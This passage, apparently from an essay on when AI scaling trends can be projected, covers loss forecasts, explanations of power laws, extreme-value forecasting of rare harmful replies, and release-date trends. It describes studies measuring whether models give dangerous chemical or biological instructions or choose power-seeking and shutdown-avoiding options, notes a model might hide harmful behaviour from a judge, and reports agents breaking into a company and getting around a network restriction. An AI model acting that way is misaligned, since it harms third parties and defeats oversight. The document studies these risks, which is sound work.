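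By the standards above, this is a strong result. When extrapolated by a factor of ten thousand, the curves with and without a floor in the earlier table differ by 0.31, far more than any measurement error, so the forecast could easily have failed. Some caution is still warranted because OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, and a developer has less reason to publish a forecast that missed. OpenAI also did not disclose the model's size or compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the exercise.

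OpenAI also tried to predict a skill, GPT-4's ability to solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered the predictions before GPT-4's training had finished. The published plot, for the third-easiest group, shows a very accurate forecast. The forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

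The method needs small models that sometimes succeed. The small models succeeded too rarely on the 15 hardest problems to give a success rate to extrapolate. A safety argument usually concerns a task like these, which today's models fail but the next models might solve.

OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of hindsight neglect. In this test, a model is told how a bet turned out and must judge whether someone was right to accept it, given the odds at the time. Several successive models did worse as they got larger, because they judged the decision by its outcome, but GPT-4 did well. Anyone who had projected the decline would have got the direction wrong, even though the loss fell smoothly as forecast.

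### Curves with breaks in them

Some scaling curves are not straight even on logarithmic axes. In double descent, for instance, the error falls as a network grows, then rises, then falls again. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases in 2022 under the name "broken neural scaling laws". In the version that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, give, the formula with a single break is:

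y = c + a·x^(−b) · (1 + (x/e)^(1/s))^(−s·Δ)

Here y is the error, x is the quantity that grows, c is a floor, and e is the location of the break. Far below e, the last bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent b. Far above e, the exponent becomes b + Δ. The number s sets how gradual the change is. If Δ equals −b, the curve is flat after the break. The levelling law built to imitate grue therefore belongs to this family, with a sharp bend at 1,000 units.

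The formula describes breaks that have already happened. If every run so far is well below e, then three of the formula's six adjustable parameters (e, s and Δ) have almost no effect on how well the curve fits, so the data can't show whether a break is coming.

Lee and colleagues object to fitting a single best curve when a company will use it to decide whether to spend more on compute. If the error has been flat over all the runs so far, the network may have reached its lowest possible error, or it may not yet have started to improve. A single curve can represent only one of these possibilities. The broken formula also predicts that if the error is rising over the last observed stretch, it will rise forever, although in practice it usually comes down again.

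They instead train a network to extrapolate. They generate a very large number of artificial scaling curves, show the network the early part of each, and train it to predict a probability distribution over the rest. Some of the curves fall smoothly, some fall in up to four stretches with breaks between them, and some fall, rise and fall again. They report that on real curves the network gives better predictions and error ranges than earlier methods, especially when few points are available.

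Lee and colleagues never let a break occur in the hidden part of an artificial training curve when the visible part is falling. They explain that "almost anything could happen" after a break, so allowing for one makes the ranges enormous and the predictions poor. This is a reasonable way to build a useful tool, but a narrow range on a falling curve then assumes the trend will continue. The range measures uncertainty about where the present curve goes, so a safety argument has to add the chance that the curve changes.

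### From loss to abilities

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave most of the safety question open. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same compute and nearly the same data, and Chinchilla reached a lower loss. It scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, the same on two, and lower on four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios). It also did worse on four of 62 language tasks from BIG-bench, including mathematical induction.

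The loss did not indicate how other behaviour would change. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and earlier work had found that larger models did worse on it. Given ten examples, Chinchilla answered 67% correctly, against 44% for Gopher. The DeepMind team also scored 25,000 unprompted samples from each model for toxicity, and the averages were almost identical, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

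Lower loss did go with better scores on average, so loss is a fair guide to general competence, but it is a poor guide to any one skill, and an inability argument depends on particular skills. Forecasts of average scores have also been wrong. In 2021, 73 forecasters with good records predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla exceeded that score in March 2022.

Kaplan's team had warned of this at the start, comparing loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth while revealing nothing about the inventions behind it.

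The link between loss and ability has become looser since then, because developers now use much of their compute for reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Inference compute is what a model uses when it answers, for example by working through many steps first. Either can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The loss laws still apply to the first stage of training, but they don't predict the gains from later stages.

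OpenAI published two plots when it introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Both showed scores on a mathematics competition rising steadily with the logarithm of compute. One plotted the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other the compute the model used for thinking. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so nobody outside the company could use the plots to fit or test a law.

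Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues published a more usable study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in October 2025. After more than 400,000 hours of processor time, they chose an S-curve with a ceiling instead of a power law, and used it to predict correctly how a run of up to 100,000 hours would perform. But different training methods had different ceilings, so a forecast covers only one method, and a better method can raise the ceiling. Hestness's team found that improved model designs did not change the exponent for text, which is a large part of why loss forecasts have worked so well across generations of models. Nobody has yet shown anything as stable for reinforcement learning.

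## Whether an explanation makes a regularity safer to project

A track record shows how far people have successfully extended a curve, but not what would make the curve stop holding. Many scientists would say that knowing that requires an explanation, and that a regularity nobody can explain deserves less trust than one with a theory behind it. This is a practical question for scaling laws, because several groups have proposed explanations that imply different limits.

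### Facts that license an induction

In 2003 Norton proposed the material theory of induction. He compared two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Both are enumerative inductions, but the first is strong and the second is weak, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton held that facts like this, rather than any universal rule, license every good induction. The licensing fact also determines how strong the inference is. Some elements, such as sulphur, have several crystal forms that melt at different temperatures, so a careful chemist allows for exceptions.

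The obvious objection is that this leads to a regress, much like the circularity in appeals to natural kinds. People learned by induction that elements have uniform properties. Another fact must justify that induction, and people had to learn that fact by induction too, and so on.

Norton answered that this regress is ordinary science. Chemists can say why they believe elements are uniform and why they believe those reasons, citing particular findings at each step that anyone can examine. He left open where these chains of reasons end, but argued that nobody had shown the ending to be a problem. In later work he compared the facts of science to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up. He thought defenders of a universal rule were worse off, because they can support it only with the rule itself or with a more general one.

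Like Boyd's position, this doesn't answer Hume's problem of induction, and it is hard to say what justified the earliest human inductions, which people made before they knew any general facts. But a regulator doesn't start from nothing, and can ask a developer which fact justifies a particular forecast and what evidence supports that fact.

Norton's theory also allows a fact to license a projection without explaining the regularity. Chemists knew that pure elements melt at constant temperatures long before anyone could explain why bismuth melts at 271°C. Hestness's team found that better network designs left the exponent for text unchanged. This finding likewise supports carrying an exponent over from one design to the next, although nobody knows why it holds.

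### From an explanation to a limit

The argument that explanations make projection safer has three premises:

1. An explanation of a regularity identifies the conditions on which the regularity depends.
2. Someone who knows those conditions can work out where they hold, which gives the regularity's domain of validity.
3. Within that domain the regularity will continue, and outside it a forecaster knows not to rely on it.

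If all three are true, people can know in advance how far they can project an explained regularity, but they discover the limit of an unexplained one when a projection fails. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to identify such limits. They point out that every branch of physical science breaks down somewhere, and that scientists teach these limits along with the science.

Boyle's law is a good test case. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by treating a gas as tiny moving particles that produce pressure by hitting the walls of their container. In half the volume, they hit each part of the wall twice as often. This reasoning assumes that the particles take up almost none of the space. Bernoulli saw that the assumption must fail in very compressed air and worked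 out a correction, about a century before anyone had good measurements at high pressure.

Modern figures show where the limit falls. The molecules in 28 grams of nitrogen make about 0.039 litres unavailable to one another.

| Pressure in atmospheres | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume by Boyle's law, in litres (20°C) | 24 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Share that the molecules take up | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16% | over 100% |

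At 1,000 atmospheres, Boyle's law predicts a smaller volume than the gas molecules need. The real volume is roughly twice the predicted one.

Carbon dioxide shows a gap in this argument. At 20°C it turns into a liquid at just under 60 atmospheres, a pressure at which its molecules would take up only about a tenth of the space. It liquefies because its molecules attract one another, which Bernoulli's explanation left out. Johannes van der Waals included both molecular size and attraction in his equation in 1873. Anyone relying on Bernoulli's explanation alone would have expected the regularity to fail at high pressure, but it fails at a much lower pressure than the explanation suggests. The first premise is therefore too strong, since an explanation may identify only some of the conditions on which a regularity depends.

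An explanation can also be wrong. In 1687 Isaac Newton showed that a gas would obey Boyle's law if its particles repelled their nearest neighbours with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them. He left open whether real gases behave this way, and we now know that they don't. Boyle's measurements supported Newton's explanation as well as Bernoulli's, since both imply the same law. But the two explanations imply different limits on where the law holds. Newton's requires that the repulsion reach no further than the nearest particles, and a forecaster who believed it would have had no reason to worry about the size of the particles.

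Goodman's riddle applies to explanations as well as to curves. When the data fit two explanations equally well, a forecaster doesn't know what to watch for, much as a forecaster with two equally good curves doesn't know what will happen next. Physicists eventually had other reasons to prefer the explanation of gases by moving particles. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell deduced from it that the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density. The result surprised him, but experiments a few years later agreed with it. An explanation makes a regularity safer to project only if it has support from evidence other than the regularity it explains.

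### Planetary distances and the colours of hydrogen

In the eighteenth century the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicized a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. If the Earth's distance is 1, Mercury's is 0.4, and each planet beyond Mercury is at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k, with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. The rule also gave a distance of 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter, where no planet was then known.

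| | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Ceres | Jupiter | Saturn | Uranus | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 38.8 |
| Actual | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 2.77 | 5.20 | 9.58 | 19.2 | 30.1 |

Bode published the rule in 1772, when Saturn was the most distant planet known. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, about twice as far from the Sun as Saturn and within about 2% of the rule's next value. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, almost exactly at the distance the rule gave for the gap between Mars and Jupiter. The rule then had a strong record, with two successful predictions, one of them far beyond the original data.

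The Titius-Bode rule failed for Neptune, discovered in 1846, because it overestimated the planet's distance from the Sun by 29%. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier had both taken their starting guess for that distance from the rule, then used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate Neptune's position from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus. An observer in Berlin found the planet within one degree of the direction Le Verrier gave, although Le Verrier had placed it much too far away.

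Nobody could say what conditions the Titius-Bode rule depended on, so nobody could check whether a planet beyond Uranus met them. In 1998 Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems and rejected those whose planets were too close together to be stable. The remaining systems generally fitted rules of this type about as well as the Solar System does. On that account, the rule fitted the known planets because a flexible formula can match rough, uneven spacing, and the fit gave no reason to expect the rule to predict the next planet's position precisely.

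A formula can make correct predictions before anyone can explain it. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the four visible lines in the light from hydrogen: 364.56 nanometres × n²/(n² − 4), with n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. He did not know why it worked, but it also gave the correct wavelengths for lines in the ultraviolet. He suggested replacing the 4 with other square numbers, and the resulting formulas described sets of lines that physicists found in the following decades. Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913.

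Balmer's formula rested on four points and the Titius-Bode rule on six, and both look like numerology, but someone in 1885 could have seen two reasons to trust Balmer's formula more. First, it matched its lines to within about one part in 40,000, while the planetary rule missed Mars by 5% and needed a special exception for Mercury. A very precise match is much harder to get by luck. Second, astronomers knew that hydrogen gives the same lines in a laboratory and in a star, which is a licensing fact in Norton's sense. They had no comparable reason to think that a planet's place in the sequence fixes its distance from the Sun.

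### Why loss might follow a power law

Scaling laws are far less precise than Balmer's formula, but people have tested them much further than the Titius-Bode rule. A neural network's developer can record every parameter and every adjustment, so Simon and colleagues see complexity, not lack of access, as the obstacle to a theory. They list several candidate explanations for the power law.

The exponent of a scaling law may depend on d, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A photograph may contain a million numbers, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan pictured a network as dividing this d-dimensional space into N pieces and fitting a flat surface to each. The width of a piece shrinks as N^(−1/d), and the squared error of a flat approximation shrinks as the fourth power of the width, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The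 exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's team measured for language models in 2020 would correspond to about 53 dimensions.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn separate skills in order of how often each is needed to predict the training text. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and a network has room for n skills, then the loss from the skills it hasn't learned falls in proportion to n^(−α). A network may learn each skill abruptly, but the total loss would still fall smoothly because there are so many skills. This fits the evidence that particular abilities can jump while loss does not.

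A third proposal attributes part of the loss to how networks store features of language. A network of width m has only m perpendicular directions, and language has many more features than that, so the network stores them in directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m, so the interference between features and the part of the loss it causes fall as 1/m.

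All three imply a power law, but they differ about what would alter its exponent.

| Explanation | What would change the exponent |
|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | Data that vary in more or fewer independent ways |
| Skills in order of frequency | Text in which rare skills are relatively more or less common |
| Superposition | A network that stores few enough features to keep them from overlapping |

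In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could yet predict the observed exponents robustly across realistic settings. They regard such predictions as the decisive test, which is sensible because each explanation was designed to produce a power law, so producing one is weak evidence for it. An explanation that predicted the exponent before anyone trained a network would have support similar to what Maxwell found for moving particles.

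The closest attempt is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026). They start from the idea that more training text lets a model use words further back. The statistical relation between two tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β), and the random noise in measuring it from a sample of P tokens is about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect relations only up to the distance at which they are as weak as the noise, and this distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Seeing n tokens back reduces the uncertainty about the next token, and the uncertainty above the minimum falls as n^(−γ). The loss above the minimum therefore falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

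They measured γ and β on two collections of text and compared the predicted exponents with those of networks trained from scratch. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by AI models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. The measured loss curves for both collections were consistent with the predictions, with no parameter adjusted to make them fit. One weakness is that γ can't be counted directly from text, so they estimated it from the losses of trained networks. They checked that networks of quite different designs gave the same value.

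This explanation comes with limits, as the argument for explanations requires. It should fail once a model can use its whole context (all the text it can take in at once). It should also fail for shallow networks, which can't quickly learn to use the tokens within reach. A less obvious limit comes from the Wikipedia articles, where the relation between tokens fades at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at a different rate after that. The predicted exponent uses only the short-distance rate. If the theory is right, the scaling curve for this text should bend once there is enough text for models to look back further than 32 tokens. A power law fitted to the smaller runs would not predict the bend.

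The experiments tested distances of only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory holds for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and have contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

Liu and Gore (2026) defend nearly the opposite view in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that general features of the networks fix the exponents and that the data hardly affect them. In their formula, the loss above the floor is the sum of three terms, which fall as the inverse cube root of training time, 1/width and 1/depth. The cube root comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Softmax makes the adjustments to the network shrink in a regular way as its predictions grow more confident. New data or a new design would change the size of each term but not its exponent.

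Liu and Gore fitted their formula to existing models. They measured the losses of the public Pythia series at successive points in training. For four of these models they let the exponent for training time vary, and it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The exponent for data in the Chinchilla experiments was 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in the replication, on either side of one third. An exponent of one third would be notable if it held, because Simon and colleagues had remarked that the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions. But in most of the fits Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance and excluded the runs with too little training, and they present their view as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

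They also suggest how the two theories could both be right. Early in training, when a model's predictions are still vague, the exponent may depend on the data, as Cagnetta and colleagues found. Later, when its predictions are sharp, the one-third law may hold. If so, a forecaster who measured the exponent in small, briefly trained models would get one that does not apply later in training.

The difference between the theories is large in practice. If a developer collects a hundred times as much text, an exponent of 0.141 leaves 52% of the loss above the floor, and an exponent of one third leaves 22%. The two explanations of the same curve also give opposite answers about whether a shortage of new text will end the trend, much as Newton's and Bernoulli's explanations gave different limits for Boyle's law. In the theory based on language statistics, a model needs more distinct text to detect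 weaker relations, so a shortage would slow the fall in loss. Liu and Gore think that training is limited by the number of steps, and that repeating good data could keep the loss falling.

Other recent results leave the question open. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on random walks on graphs and found power laws in the loss even when the data contained none. This counts against the claim that power laws in loss must come from power laws in the data. But the exponents shifted steadily when they trained on increasingly simplified natural language, which is some evidence against the view that the exponents don't depend on the data.

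Physicists use a method called the renormalization group to work out which details of a system affect its large-scale behaviour. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, apply it to simplified networks that are close to the limit of infinite width. A result of this type for real language models would justify projecting a scaling law across every change that doesn't affect large-scale behaviour. So far, the result covers only much simpler networks and assumes that the data follow a power law.

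No explanation of scaling laws is therefore secure enough to set the limits of a forecast. The candidate explanations are still useful as a list of things to watch, such as changes in the training text or a switch to repeated data. A forecaster who is unsure which explanation is right should allow for the failure each one implies. Nguyen describes researchers as mostly starting with a reproducible result and exploring from there, and seldom deriving a prediction from theory and then testing it.

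### Forecasting rare behaviour with a theorem behind it

One forecasting method in AI safety has a mathematical theory behind it, although the theory concerns the number of questions people ask a model, not the model's size. A developer might test a model on a thousand harmful requests before release, while users send billions of requests a day after it. The test will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, use the small test to forecast such failures.

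They start from the fact that a model's replies are partly random. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses has some small chance p of producing the harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. They can often calculate p for a particular reply without waiting for it to occur, because the model assigns a probability to every token. For each request, p measures how close the model came to failing, while an ordinary test would record only a pass.

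The largest of these numbers determine most of the risk, and extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve. In a similar way, under fairly general conditions, the highest values among many independent draws tend towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises, and assume that the highest scores follow the shape called Gumbel. For that shape, if S(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ, then at high scores

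log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one request in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting back to probabilities, −log p for the worst of n requests falls as a power of n.

Suppose that the worst request in a hundred has one chance in a million of producing the harmful reply, and the worst in a thousand has one chance in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

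| Number of requests | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for the worst request | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who saw only the first thousand replies would very probably have seen no failure at all.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the rate was 86%.

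Some forecasts were still far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities in this experiment were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, never averaging more than 0.02. In a smaller experiment they measured p by sampling replies repeatedly, which is closer to real use, and the average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases in that setting, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

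The theory also identifies which data to use. Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel method with fitting a bell curve to all the scores and extending its upper end. Underestimating the worst case is the dangerous error in a safety argument, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The bell curve fits the ordinary requests, which make up most of the sample but provide little information about the extreme ones.

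They repeated the exercise with a different behaviour. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and measured how often each led the model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. These were multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to what a model does when it acts freely.

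Because the method rests on a theorem, its conditions are explicit. The requests after release must come from the same distribution as those in the test and be independent of one another. The highest scores must follow the Gumbel shape. If they follow the shape with a heavier tail, a straight line will underestimate the risk. The sample must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The theorem guarantees that the line eventually becomes straight but doesn't give the number of requests needed, and a fit to ten points can't reliably show that the sample is large enough. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten, so they are also projecting when they expect the method to extend to billions of requests.

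The probability p is also hard to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a different method, which builds an unsafe version of the model and relies on a second AI model to judge which replies are harmful. A capable model could conceal its harmful behaviour from the judge, which would make the forecast too low. The requirement of a single distribution of requests is also hard to meet. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that estimating such a probability requires an explicit and reproducible distribution over inputs. A developer can write one down for a test but not for the requests the public will send.

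A developer can also try to make the regularity hold. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model further so that the Gumbel method forecasts its worst failures more accurately. This could give good reason to trust the forecast on tasks like those used in the training, but much less reason to trust it on others.

The scores belong to one set of parameters, so a developer has to measure them again and fit a new line for the next model or after further training. The method also doesn't cover changes in what people ask. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt, so requests after a release may be unlike any in the test. They suggest continuing to measure the highest scores during deployment and refitting the line as new requests arrive.

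## Trends that depend on what people do

Developers, like attackers, can end a regularity through their choices. An evaluation trend continues only while developers keep buying computers, finding better methods and releasing what they build, and they read the same charts as forecasters. The philosophers Frank Jackson and James Woodward each placed a condition on projection that is useful here. Jackson asked whether the observed cases would have been the same if nobody had observed them, and Woodward asked whether a regularity survives when someone interferes with it.

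### Would it have been so if nobody had looked?

Someone who has only seen lobsters in restaurants might expect lobsters in the sea to be red. Most are dark and turn red when cooked. The inference fails because the restaurant lobsters would not have been red if they had been left in the sea.

Jackson turned this thought into a condition in 1975. As *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) states it, we can project a property from a sample only if each thing in the sample that has the property would still have had it outside the sample. Green meets this condition and grue does not, as in the example of the museum emeralds.

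Thorn and Schurz think a condition like this is probably necessary, but show that it isn't enough. Suppose a jeweller records the exact weights of a hundred green emeralds, and no two emeralds weigh exactly the same. Take the property of having a weight on the list or being blue. All hundred stones have it, and they would have had it even if the jeweller had never seen them. But if the other emeralds have it too, they must all be blue, since their weights aren't on the list.

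To fix this, they add a rule that we should not project a property when our evidence for it depends on another property that we know is far more common inside the sample than outside it. We know that the hundred stones have the odd property only because their weights are on the list, and we know that hardly any other emerald has a weight on the list, so we should not project the odd property to other emeralds.

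Thorn and Schurz build their own account on reliability. They describe ideal conditions for induction, in which every possible sample is equally likely and the choice of sample doesn't change what the things are like, a condition they call domain stability. In a simulation, they drew random samples of 100 things from a collection of 10,000 and compared how common a property was in the sample and in the full collection. For an ordinary property, the average gap was never more than about 0.04. For a property built like grue, it could reach 0.99. For example, if all 10,000 emeralds are green, then all 100 in the sample are "green and in the sample, or not green and outside it", but none of the other 9,900 are, so the property's frequency is 100% in the sample and 1% in the collection.

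A grue speaker might claim that grue is the property that stays fixed whichever stones we pick. Thorn and Schurz reply, much as Norton did, that which property stays fixed is a question of fact, and that common sense and science support green.

Evaluation trends don't meet either ideal condition. Past models can't be a random sample of a group that includes future models. Testing also changes later models, because developers study the scores and train the next model to do better where the last one did badly. Loss on text that nobody trains on is closer to the colour of an emerald, since measuring it leaves the model unchanged and gives developers little they can train on directly.

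### Would it survive an intervention?

The American philosopher James Woodward, in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), judged generalizations by whether they still hold under interventions. An intervention changes one quantity without affecting the other except through that change. A falling barometer usually means a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Compressing a gas to half its volume does double its pressure, as Boyle's law predicts. Woodward treated this invariance as a matter of degree, since even Boyle's law fails at high enough pressures.

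Scaling laws do fairly well by this standard, since the Chinchilla formula described the losses of models whose size and amount of training text the experimenters had chosen. Trends against release date do badly, because delaying a release doesn't change the model. If a company finishes a model in March and holds it back until September, a trend that doubles every 207 days predicts a time horizon about 85% longer than it would have for a March release.

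A forecaster can predict something without being able to control it, as a sailor does when using a barometer to decide whether to leave harbour. But the barometer predicts storms only while air pressure, and not someone's hand, moves the needle. Similarly, a trend in capability against release date predicts future capability only while its causes keep growing as they did before. A regulator who uses such a trend is making an assumption about how a few companies will behave, and ought to examine it.

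### What the release date stands for

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the numbers that best predict the scores through

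score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests. The fit uses no dates, but the best score still rose by a steady 0.55 or so a year. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Ho and colleagues also split this growth into its sources. They assume that, among models that share a recipe, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F, so that C = k ln F + b. They estimated k at 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models. The term b, which covers better algorithms, rose by about 0.30 a year among leading models. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was growing four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, compute adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or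 about 0.25, to C each year. Adding the 0.30 from better algorithms gives total growth of about 0.55 a year.

We can use these figures to calculate the effect of a slowdown in spending. The last column uses Ho and colleagues' fitted conversion between capability and time horizon, in which each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Total | Doubling time of the horizon |
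|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 4.1 months |
| 2 times | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 5.5 months |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 7.6 months |

These numbers are rough, since the estimates of k ran from 0.12 to 0.20 and the gain from algorithms could be from 0.1 to 0.5. The bottom row is probably too fast, because researchers need compute to try new algorithms. But all three rows fit the same history, and a chart with only dates on its horizontal axis gives no reason to choose between them.

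### The change in 2024

The causes behind the index seem to have changed once already. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines, which fit best when they met in April 2024. The best score rose by 0.352 a year before then and by 0.689 a year afterwards. Epoch's page *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, also reports that growth after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before, at about 15 points a year on the published index's scale.

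Extending the old line from April 2024 to GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have given a value about 0.45 units too low. By the same conversion, that is a fivefold error in the time horizon.

Ho and colleagues think the likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. Every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a line fitted to the data up to September 2024 falls below their scores. OpenAI introduced o1 five months after the estimated break, but this mismatch may not matter much, because a break fitted to a few record-setting models is hard to date. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of artificial datasets that had none. METR's time horizons are better evidence of a real change, because they are measured on different tasks and began growing faster at about the same time. The faster rate has also lasted, with Epoch estimating in September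 2026 that growth since September 2024 had been 14 points a year.

Nothing in the scores from before 2024 indicated that a new training method was about to arrive. Ho and colleagues extend the trend to 2028, but they say their forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend. They mention that slower growth in compute, or AI systems that speed up AI research, could change it.

### Pauses

Developers can also decide to pause training. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In late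 September, after another OpenAI agent got around a network restriction, the Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

If horizons double every four months, a two-week pause lowers them by about 8%, which is too little to measure. A six-month pause at every leading company would leave them at about a third of what the trend predicts. Past release dates can't show how likely such a pause is, because that depends on incidents, competitors and governments.

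A shelved release creates a different problem for anyone using the trend as evidence of safety. The company may still use the model internally while the public chart shows progress slowing, so a regulator worried about what happens inside the company could not rely on that chart.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Computer chips offer a longer record of a trend that depended on people. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The industry came to plan around the trend, and companies expected to lose to their competitors if they fell behind it. The Semiconductor Industry Association built it into its technology roadmap so that chip designers and their suppliers could aim for the same dates. Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,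 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked).

A shared target can make a regularity easier to project, as long as companies can afford to meet it. Moore's law became steadily more expensive to sustain. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The line on a chart of components against years stays straight, so it doesn't show this increase in effort.

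Dennard scaling applied to the same chips, but it ended. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor s. Its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) falls by a factor of s, and it can switch s times as fast. Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls by a factor of s × s² ÷ s = s². The transistor's area also falls by a factor of s², so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same, and each generation of chips can run faster without getting hotter.

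The clock speed of Intel's chips rose from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a roughly 150-fold increase. Another fifteen years at that rate would have given nearly 580 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2019 reached 5. Growth slowed because engineers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistor, since below a certain voltage transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to continue the trend but could not. They kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip.

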